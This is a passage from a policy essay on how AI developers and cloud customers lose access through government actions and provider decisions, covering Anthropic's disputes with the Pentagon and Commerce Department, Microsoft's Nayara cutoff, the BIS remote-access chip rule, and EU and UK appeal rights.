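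Anthropic also complained that the department had skipped the notice and chance to respond required by the 2018 act. The majority rejected Anthropic's entire challenge. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over how the act applied to Anthropic.

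The act's exception for urgent cases lets an agency act first and hear the company afterwards. The exception is reasonable because an agency that discovers a hidden flaw in its software cannot leave it in place for 30 days. Anthropic's case seems less urgent, since the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating a new contract the day after the designation. It could have heard Anthropic's side in the first 30 days and still had five months for the removal.

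The appeal was quick for an American court but took more than six months. If the 180 days ran without interruption, they ended in early September, about three weeks before the ruling. In that case, a victory would have come too late to keep Claude in the department's systems, though it would have helped Anthropic compete for later contracts.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse based this on three major cases since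 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

### The export order of June 12

On June 12, while both lawsuits were under way, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such a letter imposes a license requirement on one company by notifying it directly, so the government does not have to publish a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them.

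Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company may have had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

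Anthropic was the provider here, and its customers lost access to models rather than to rented chips. Their position was much like that of Railway's users, who lost service because of a decision about someone else.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter cited "national security authorities". Customers can learn from such a reference which kind of law the government used, but not what it feared the models would do or who might misuse them.

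Anthropic had three formal options, none of them attractive:

- It could apply for licenses, which would have been impractical for a product with users all over the world.
- Export regulations allow appeals against many individual decisions to the head of BIS, but Lutnick, who had signed the letter, is that official's superior.
- It could sue, but it would have faced the same limits on judicial review as Apex.

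As an American company, Anthropic had a more realistic constitutional claim than Apex. It had also persuaded a judge in March that other parts of the same administration had probably retaliated against it. But it would have needed evidence that the June order was also retaliatory, and the Commerce Department had not taken part in the contract dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic negotiated instead. The Commerce Department authorized release to specific trusted partners, then ended the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1 as part of an agreement with the government, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

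### Why negotiation was the quickest

| Decision | First relief | Position at the latest ruling or settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's listing, January 14, 2021 | Injunction after 8 weeks | Off the list after just over 4 months |
| Hesai's listing, January 31, 2024 | None | Won the right to reply after 2½ years, but still listed |
| Ban on Anthropic, February 27, 2026, and designation under the 2010 law | Injunction after 27 days | Judgment for Anthropic after 6 months |
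| Anthropic's designation under the 2018 act, March 3, 2026 | None | Upheld after almost 7 months; rehearing requested |
| Export order to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Restrictions ended after 18 days | Settled without a court |

Talks with the Commerce Department could move quickly because nobody had to decide who was right. Lutnick needed only to be satisfied that the risk had become acceptable, whereas a judge needs a file, written arguments from both sides and reasons that will survive an appeal. Lutnick also did not need the unanimous vote of several departments that removal from the Entity List requires.

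Both sides also had strong reasons to settle. Every day of the shutdown cost Anthropic sales and drove customers to competitors. The government wanted Anthropic's help. By April, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's opinion, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using an earlier Mythos model, and Amodei had discussed further cooperation with White House officials.

The advantage in speed is smaller than it appears in the table. Judge Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as long as the June talks took. Most of the delay in court comes afterwards, while the parties argue over a permanent result. Temporary relief may matter most to a developer whose service is down, and courts can provide it quickly when the facts are clear and the law permits review.

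Negotiation had also failed in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic could offer the Commerce Department assurances about its models, but the Pentagon wanted it to give up two restrictions that Anthropic considered essential. No procedure would have settled that disagreement. But the court could distinguish the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier from its attempt to stop everyone else from doing business with Anthropic.

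A lawsuit can also make a negotiation fairer. Xiaomi reached its agreement with the government only after a judge had found the evidence inadequate, so it did not have to offer to change its business. DJI asked the Pentagon to remove its designation before suing, and officials, who had little to lose by refusing at that point, turned it down.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the June settlement a "fragile truce". The settlement left no public explanation that other developers could use to avoid a similar order, whereas Judge Lin's opinion gives 59 pages of reasons that another company can cite. The customers who lost access in June had no part in the talks, and the agreement gave the Commerce Department no reason to say so if it had been mistaken about the danger.

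## Providers applying government rules to Nayara Energy and to Chinese AI companies

The Commerce Department named Anthropic in its June order, so Anthropic knew whom to negotiate with. More often, a government writes a general rule and leaves companies to decide how it applies to each customer. Microsoft made such a judgment in July 2025, when it cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because of European Union sanctions. Since November 2026, a US export rule has required cloud providers to make similar judgments about Chinese AI companies.

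### How Microsoft cut off Nayara

Nayara runs a refinery in Gujarat and more than 6,750 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. A partly Russian consortium owns another 49.13%, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The EU put Nayara on its Russia sanctions list on July 18, 2025, mainly because of Rosneft's stake, as WorldECR (2025) reported.

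Microsoft then blocked Nayara's email, its collaboration tools and the data its employees kept in Microsoft's cloud. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports that Nayara had paid for its licenses in full and received no warning. Nayara said the decision rested solely on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Microsoft has not publicly said which provision it thought applied.

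The length of the suspension is uncertain. Rediff (2025) dated it to Monday, July 28, but Nayara announced its lawsuit and the court took it up that same day, so the suspension had probably begun earlier. If it began after the EU listing, it lasted between 2 and 12 days.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect one side of a contract while an arbitrator decides the dispute. Nayara argued that Microsoft had breached the contract and asked for an interim injunction restoring service. On July 28 Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav directed Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored service two days later, before the scheduled hearing.

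Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favor, while Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, describes the outcome as a withdrawal. Both descriptions fit, because the case ended when there was nothing left to dispute. The court told Microsoft to address any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred, but no judge ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the contract. Another customer in Nayara's position could therefore cite how quickly Nayara got a result, but no legal conclusion.

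### Whether the sanctions required the cutoff

EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for any business they do at least partly there. Nayara argued that the sanctions were not binding in the United States or India, according to Dhanam Online's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*. Microsoft is American, and Nayara sued its Indian subsidiary, but Microsoft also has subsidiaries and data centers in the EU. If any of these supplied part of Nayara's service, the sanctions could have covered that part.

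Nayara was still on the EU's list when Microsoft restored service, so Microsoft must have concluded that it could lawfully provide at least some of what it had cut off, perhaps from outside the EU. It said at the time that it was still in discussions with the EU. A company can reasonably need a few days to work out which subsidiary supplies what, but Microsoft could have asked Nayara for help with that before shutting off its email.

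EU law gives companies little reason to delay cutting off a listed customer. Article 10 of Regulation 269/2014, the main EU sanctions law on Russian asset freezes, protects a company that withholds resources from a listed party in good faith, unless it was negligent. A company that keeps supplying a listed party while its lawyers investigate has less protection, because it already knows about the listing.

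Other companies also reacted to the listing. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara had to scale back operations at its refinery because it was running out of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. The Delhi case did not address the shipowners. A customer can therefore get one supplier's decision reversed and still suffer from the listing that prompted it.

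### Nayara's EU listing

A company on the EU's list can ask the Council, made up of member states' ministers, to reconsider, or challenge the listing in the EU's General Court. No ruling on Nayara's listing has been widely reported, more than 16 months after the EU imposed it.

Nayara might stay on the EU sanctions list even if it wins in court. In September 2026 the General Court annulled the Council's decisions of September 2024 and September 2025 to keep Oleg Tkach, a former Russian senator, under sanctions, but he stayed on the list, according to Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026). The Council normally renews these listings every six months, so a ruling against an old decision can leave a newer one in force, a problem Hesai also had with the Pentagon's list.

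Nayara's dispute with Microsoft was resolved much faster, partly because it was narrower. Microsoft had to decide only whether it could lawfully supply email to a refinery in India, and it could reverse its decision without anyone's consent. Nayara was also an unusually strong opponent, with about 8% of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global. Microsoft would not have wanted an Indian judge to examine whether it could cut off such a company under European law. A small AI startup could file the same petition but would put far less pressure on its provider.

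### The remote-access rule

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed its earlier opinion that supplying computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an article from the data center company Introl, describes how the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It also describes $1.2 billion in contracts that gave Tencent the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider.

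BIS restricted this business with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know that the data center will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including Iran and North Korea.

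A data center also needs a license if it later starts serving such a company with chips it already has. BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more favorable than the presumption of denial that Apex and Megaspeed face.

The rule is 132 pages long, and BIS released it only three days before it took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS invoked the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but providers must follow the rule in the meantime.

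### The threshold in chips

A volume of compute is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can process numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data do not count.

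For example, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by that gives about 760 chips. The table shows the same calculation for newer chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 | About 760 |
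| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack (Blackwell Ultra) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | About 86 |

The Rubin figure uses Nvidia's stated speed for training. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for running finished models, which would reduce the number of chips needed to reach the threshold to 60. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a single rack comes close to the threshold or passes it, depending on which speed counts.

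If INF Tech's chips were B200s, it rented about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's contracts covered about 45 times the threshold. But the threshold also covers much smaller developers, and it will cover more of them as chips get faster unless BIS raises it. TPP measures how fast chips could run, regardless of how long a customer uses them. A company that rents 400 B200s for a week has the same TPP as one that rents them for three years.

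The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones that share work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm describes the threshold as applying to compute for "companies" from the restricted countries, whereas Wiley refers to compute for "an entity". If the chips rented by all such companies count together, a provider with several Chinese customers could exceed the threshold and face a licensing problem by accepting one more, even one renting only 20 chips.

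### What a provider has to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which US export law defines broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A provider therefore cannot protect itself by never asking who owns its customers, though it has a good defense if it checked carefully and was deceived.

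The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. The license requirement itself is narrower and depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If a Chinese fund owns 10% of a startup, the provider must look into that stake, but it would not normally make the fund the startup's parent.

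Majority ownership is simpler, though the result can be surprising. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* pointed out that an earlier rule would have treated the Swedish carmaker Volvo as Chinese because China's Geely owns most of it. The government never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it, but the new rule is also based on the ultimate parent company and would probably treat Volvo the same way.

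Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show a shopper or social media user, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, which runs TikTok and also develops large language models. The same chips can run both kinds of system, and a provider may not be able to tell which one a customer is running, especially if the customer encrypts its work. The provider would then have to rely on the customer's word or demand more access than the customer wants to give.

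Data centers already supplying more than the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS also made assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable. A provider that fears penalties for past rentals has another reason to drop its Chinese customers quickly.

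### A customer wrongly classed as Chinese-owned

Suppose a startup headquartered in Singapore rents 400 B200s in Malaysia, which puts it above the threshold. Its two founders are Chinese citizens who live in Singapore and hold most of the shares. A venture fund in Shenzhen owns 18%. No Chinese company controls the startup, so on a straightforward reading the rule does not cover it. But the provider's screening software finds the fund's Shenzhen address, and an employee classifies the startup as Chinese-owned.

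The startup's best chance is to persuade the provider by sending its share register and any agreements about who appoints directors. With these documents, a careful employee could settle the question in an afternoon. But the large providers do not promise any appeal against a suspension in their standard contracts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule does not describe any way for a customer to dispute its classification.

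The provider could also apply for a license. BIS places this duty on the exporter or, when an existing data center changes how it uses its chips, on the owner, operator or other party making the transfer. The startup is not sending chips anywhere, so it has nothing of its own to license. If the provider applied, BIS would probably return the application with a note that no license was needed, which is the ruling the startup wants, but the startup cannot make the provider apply.

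A license might also arrive too late for an existing customer. Export regulations give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and officials can exclude time spent waiting for information from that limit. A provider that applied on the day the rule took effect could reach the February deadline without an answer.

Under the general export regulations, the startup can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and BIS is supposed to answer within 30 days. An opinion that an 18% investor is not an ultimate parent would be useful, but it would depend on facts supplied by the startup, and the provider would not have to act on it. BIS may also need to consult others before answering. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National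 Security Council.

If the provider closes the account anyway, BIS can truthfully say that it made no decision about the startup, and the provider can say that it was following a government rule. The startup could sue for breach of contract, arguing that the rule never applied to it, but its contract would limit the damages. Nayara's petition suggests that an early request for an injunction would be more useful than a claim for money, if the startup could find a court willing to hear it quickly.

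### Why refusing is safer for the provider

The penalties for breaking US export law are much like those for breaking sanctions, and on a large contract they can reach twice its value. BIS also threatens to put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. For a company that rents out AI chips, losing the right to buy more of them could be worse than these penalties. The government does not penalize a provider for turning away a customer that the rule does not cover.

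At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, the startup would pay about $14 million a year for its 400 chips. If the provider keeps 20% of that, it earns $2.8 million. If it would owe $28 million, twice the value of the contract, should the startup turn out to be covered, it does better to refuse whenever it thinks the chance of this is above 10%. If it would also lose access to new chips, bringing the total loss to $280 million, the threshold falls to 1%, so it would turn away even a startup it was 98% sure was not covered.

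Making the provider compensate customers it wrongly refuses would help less than one might expect. If it owed the startup $5 million for a wrongful refusal, it would tolerate a risk of about 24% in the first case, up from 10%, but less than 3% in the second. When a provider could lose its supply of chips, reliable rulings from BIS would probably help innocent customers more than compensation would, because a ruling removes most of the uncertainty.

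A provider that makes an honest mistake is in less danger than these figures suggest, because the license requirement depends on what the provider knows. But that defense is weakest when the customer's name has already been flagged. Once its software has found the Shenzhen address, the provider must investigate or risk being held responsible for ignoring it. Turning the startup away may cost less than paying lawyers to examine its shareholders.

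A provider will pay for lawyers, apply for the license and wait if the customer's contract is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Small companies with complicated ownership are therefore the most likely to lose service by mistake, and they have the least money to challenge the decision.

A serious argument for putting pressure on providers is that BIS cannot inspect every cloud contract, and providers know far more about their customers than it does. Many providers had little reason to ask questions while renting to Chinese companies was legal and profitable. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. It also notes that the server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the exports Taiwan records to China.

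Those trade figures are evidence of physical smuggling, not of improper rentals. They support another part of the rule, which requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. They do not show that providers should refuse a Singapore startup because of one investor.

### Banks, suppliers and the first two weeks

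Banks have begun to apply the rule as well. Lenders to Asian data centers are inspecting lists of customers and asking for proof of a US export license before releasing money, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). It describes three affected deals:

- Banks including Citi and JPMorgan Chase wanted stricter protections before sharing out a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose clients include ByteDance.
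- At least one bank declined to underwrite a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba.
- A private credit fund stepped back from a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud for chips in Thailand that Tencent was expected to use.

All three borrowers serve large Chinese companies and may be unable to repay their loans if those customers have to leave, so the lenders' concern was reasonable. But a bank that checks a customer list knows even less about the facts than the provider does. A customer whose name worries the bank may never learn that the bank was involved, because the provider could decline to renew the customer's contract.

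Nanos and colleagues also cite a Korean news report that Nvidia has told the manufacturers of its AI servers to stop supplying Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and reports that Dell and Supermicro are not filling existing orders in the region. A pause is understandable because most of those shipments now need a license. But if the suppliers are also holding back orders for American companies, which are exempt subject to reporting, they are going further than the rule requires.

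SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled in the two weeks or so since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary published on December 5. That is a large amount for such a short period, but the government may have meant to stop much of this business, and the delayed business could resume once licenses arrive. The total also does not separate the effect of the remote-access restrictions from that of the new licenses for five countries.

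Measuring mistaken refusals would require knowing how many affected customers fell outside the rule. Providers have that information in their files, but the customers they turned away often don't, because the provider may have cited only a lack of capacity.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering a broader law. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate had not passed it by early December. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although its sponsors could introduce it again.

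The Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that some forms of remote access to controlled technology count as exports. The November rule applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips that stay in an American data center are never exported, so the rule does not cover them. The Act could, because it would treat the customer's remote use of the chips as an export.

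ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes Lawler's argument that China can "access our tech through the cloud" and so avoid the controls on physical shipments. The rule now prevents much of that, which may make the bill seem less urgent to senators. But BIS can amend or suspend its own rule, as it did with the Affiliates Rule during trade talks. The Act would settle that BIS has authority over remote access, though BIS would still decide how to use it.

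The Act would have mixed effects for a customer wrongly refused service. A license for remote access could cover a named customer, and BIS would then have to decide about that customer and not only about a shipment of chips. But the provider would probably still be the applicant, and judicial review of BIS's decisions would be as limited as it is for Apex's listing.

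## Laws and proposals that would make providers give reasons and hear appeals

Under US law, a startup that loses its servers because a provider misreads an ownership rule usually has no right to an explanation or an appeal. The EU and UK have given customers of some companies more rights. The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies that store or publish other people's content, and it applies in part to cloud providers. UK rules in force since April 2026 cover banks and other payment firms rather than cloud providers, but a business can depend on its bank account as heavily as an AI developer depends on its cloud account.

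### What EU law requires of a cloud provider

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, and it puts more duties on some services than on others. A hosting service stores information at a customer's request, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes cloud and web hosting in that category. An online platform, such as Facebook, also distributes that information to the public. A company that rents servers to an AI developer is normally only a hosting service.

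| Duty | Cloud host | Online platform |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a restriction to the customer (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Hear complaints free of charge (Article 20) | No | Yes, unless it is a small company |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | Yes, unless it is a small company |
| Send its explanations to a public database (Article 24) | No | Yes, unless it is a small company |

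An Article 17 explanation must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term involved, any use of automated tools, and the customer's options for challenging the decision. The provider must send the explanation no later than the day the restriction starts, so the customer may get no advance warning. A cloud customer can use the explanation to challenge the decision in court or through any appeal process the provider chooses to run.

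Even this duty may not apply to the denials that matter most to AI developers. Article 17, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, limits the duty to cases where the provider considers "information provided by the recipient of the service" illegal or contrary to its terms.

A developer that stored malware would be entitled to an explanation. A developer whose stored model broke a specific term, such as a ban on hacking tools, would probably be entitled to one too, because the developer uploaded the code and data. But a provider that only fears what a half-trained model might do later could argue that it is not objecting to anything the developer has stored.

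Article 17 probably doesn't cover a cutoff over ownership, because the provider is objecting to who the customer is. A lawyer might argue that the shareholder details a customer gives at sign-up are also "information provided", but the duty was meant for stored content. The same problem arises when a provider drops a European customer because of a US listing.

The customer may also be unable to tell whether the duty applies. Google never told Andrew Ayer why it had suspended his company three times. A European customer in his position would not know whether Google owed it an explanation, because the duty depends on the reason for the suspension. The customer could complain to its national regulator, which can demand information from the provider, but getting an answer that way would be slow.

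### What happened when outsiders reviewed platforms' decisions

Online platforms have much heavier duties, and their record gives some idea of what an appeal right for cloud customers might achieve. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. According to Agence Europe, 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than the law. Most cloud suspensions also enforce the provider's own terms.

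A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one such body, which hears disputes about six social networks and charges users nothing. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the body made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It could examine the disputed content in only 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the material.

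The 59% figure is a poor guide for suspended customers because it includes many complaints that a platform had left harmful posts online. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed account suspensions, it overturned about 35%. But it had received the relevant material for fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension cases. The platforms may have sent the cases that were easiest to find or defend, so the 35% rate doesn't show what a full review would have found.

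Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but do not have to obey them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes the results at User Rights, a Berlin body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, though many of those rulings rested on missing information. The final outcome matched its recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

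A reviewer of cloud suspensions would need the power to demand evidence and order a remedy. The evidence would mostly be logs and account records, which the provider holds and the suspended customer may no longer be able to access.

Outside review can help even without a ruling. Eder and colleagues report that 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights ended early, after the platform saw the user's explanation and corrected its decision. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. If a cloud provider had to answer an outside reviewer, someone at the provider would at least have to read the customer's file.

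### The UK rules on closing accounts

The UK reform followed a dispute between the politician Nigel Farage and the private bank Coutts, which closed his accounts in 2023. Farage accused the bank of closing them because of his political views. An independent review found that the bank had communicated the closure inadequately, and the chief executive of its parent company, NatWest, left her job, according to Starling Insights' *ICYMI* (2026).

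HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require a bank to give 90 days' notice before it ends an open-ended contract. Banks previously had to give at least two months' notice and did not have to explain the decision. In the notice, the bank must now give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and explain how to complain to the bank and, if the customer is eligible, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

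The rules have two sets of exceptions:

- A bank need not send any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime. The same applies if it cannot complete its identity checks or if certain authorities order the closure.
- A bank may skip the 90 days, but must still give its reasons without delay, if the customer harassed its staff or gave incorrect information that led it to accept the customer.

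The exception for serious crime became broader during drafting. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) to the regulations records that an earlier version required a reasonable belief that a crime was involved. The Treasury lowered the standard to reasonable grounds for suspicion after the industry objected that belief would be too hard to establish.

The rules cover only contracts made on or after April 28, 2026, so many customers have not yet benefited. According to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*, banks may choose whether to extend the new terms to customers with earlier contracts. A bank can also exclude the protections from its contract with a business unless the business is very small or a charity, so an AI startup with 40 employees could lose them by signing a standard form.

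The ombudsman existed before the reform and is free for customers. If the customer accepts its final decision, the bank must comply, so the ombudsman has far more power than the EU's dispute bodies. Which?, a consumer organization, reports that banks closed an estimated 408,000 accounts in the 2023–24 financial year. The ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about closures and similar decisions that year, equal to about 1% of the closures, and upheld 36%, up from 27% the year before. The new duty to explain may lead more customers to complain, since they will know what to dispute.

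The complaint process can easily take longer than the 90-day notice period. A bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint before the customer can go to the ombudsman. Almost half of all ombudsman cases end within three months, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. A customer who complains on the first day of the notice period could therefore win two months after the account has closed.

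### What would carry over to compute

Copying the UK rules word for word would do little for cloud customers. The rules apply when a bank ends a contract, but most of the cloud customers who lost service by mistake, such as Railway, had only been suspended. The exception for serious crime would also exclude many of the rest. UK law counts computer misuse as a serious crime, so a provider that suspected intruders in a customer's account could cut the customer off without explanation, even if the customer was the victim.

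The exception for incorrect information is a better model. Suppose a startup describes its shareholders wrongly when it signs up, and the provider later concludes that a Chinese company controls it. Under a similar rule, the provider could stop service at once but would have to promptly explain why. If the provider had misread the share register, the startup could show the mistake within days.

A compute ombudsman would probably be the most valuable addition. It could tell a provider that an 18% investor does not control a company, and other providers would learn from its decisions how to read the rule. But it could not overrule a government. If the startup's owner really was on a sanctions list, the ombudsman could only confirm that the provider had applied the law correctly.

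### Proposals for cloud and AI services

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, has published a draft US bill in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025). The bill would forbid cloud providers to discriminate between similar customers in access, price or quality. Providers would have to publish their policies on denying service and let customers move their data out free of charge. The bill would also bar them from owning businesses that sell AI models, which would remove one motive for cutting off a rival.

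The bill lets injured customers sue for three times their losses, but it does not require providers to tell suspended customers why they were suspended or to hear their appeals. A wrongly flagged startup would have to prove that the provider had treated it worse than similar customers, and the provider would answer that a customer with a security flag is not similar to one without a flag.

Triple damages could also make providers too lenient. In the earlier example of a Singapore startup renting 400 chips, a provider that would owe $5 million for a wrongful refusal and $28 million for wrongly serving a restricted company would accept up to a 24% risk that the startup was restricted. Tripling the $5 million to $15 million would raise that limit to about 41%. Export officials would probably object to a law that made it profitable to serve customers that risky.

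Ramzanali also wants the Commerce Department to complete its January 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, without the part about reporting large AI training runs. More checks will produce more mistaken matches, but the bill adds no procedure for correcting them. Heim and Egan's version would focus on the largest users of compute, so most small customers would not be flagged, though a mistake about a large customer would do more harm.

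The type of information a provider collects also affects how easily a customer can contest it. Lu, writing about privacy and free speech, distinguishes objective measurements, such as the processing power used or the length of a training run, from subjective assessments of a model. A customer can check a figure for chip-hours against its own bill, but it would have a harder time disputing an employee's opinion that its model looks dangerous.

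No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, concerns accounts with AI services, not rented compute. It began after Anthropic banned the father of one of the campaign's founders, a paying subscriber to Claude. According to the family, he waited three to four weeks for an answer to his appeal, and the reply mentioned a violation of the usage policy without identifying it. The campaign wants clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a ban, and a way to regain the account.

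All five demands would help a cloud customer, but they do not include a deadline or an independent reviewer. A company could meet every demand by having one of its own employees reread the file after six months. The demand for data also needs limits when the customer is an AI developer. Old chat histories are mostly harmless to release, but if a provider fears that a model will help people build weapons, giving the developer a copy of the model would defeat the purpose of the cutoff.

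### Whether reasons would help evaders

A law could require providers to tell customers the category of reason for a cutoff, without the details, to limit what the explanation reveals to people trying to evade the provider's checks. A provider would say, for example, that it doubted the customer's identity, ownership or payment details, or that it had detected an intrusion, a prohibited use or a match with a government list.

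The categories must be narrow enough for an innocent customer to know what evidence to send. A startup told that the problem is "ownership" would know to send its share register, but it would learn almost nothing from "violation of our usage policy". Categories work less well when the provider fears misuse, because the customer needs to know which capability worries the provider before it can offer a test or a safeguard. In those cases, the provider could name the capability and keep its detection methods secret.

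An independent reviewer could examine evidence that the customer isn't allowed to see. A confidentiality agreement would probably be enough to protect a provider's trade secrets. If officials had passed on classified intelligence, the reviewer would need a security clearance. Clearances can take months, so there would have to be a standing panel of reviewers who already had one.

British courts have long used a similar arrangement in immigration cases that involve secret intelligence. A cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret file and argues for the person affected, but generally may not discuss the case with that person afterwards. The weakness is that the customer may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. A reviewer could partly overcome this by asking the customer broad questions, such as who had access to a group of machines in a certain month, without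 revealing why the answer matters.

### What appeals would cost a small provider

The EU requires hosting services of every size to give reasons, but exempts online platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover from running appeals. The UK's rules on bank account closures have no exemption for small firms, because HM Treasury thought customers would be confused if their rights depended on the size of their bank. The Treasury expects the rules to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years, mostly for learning the rules and updating systems. That is about £19 per closed account at the 2023–24 rate of closures.

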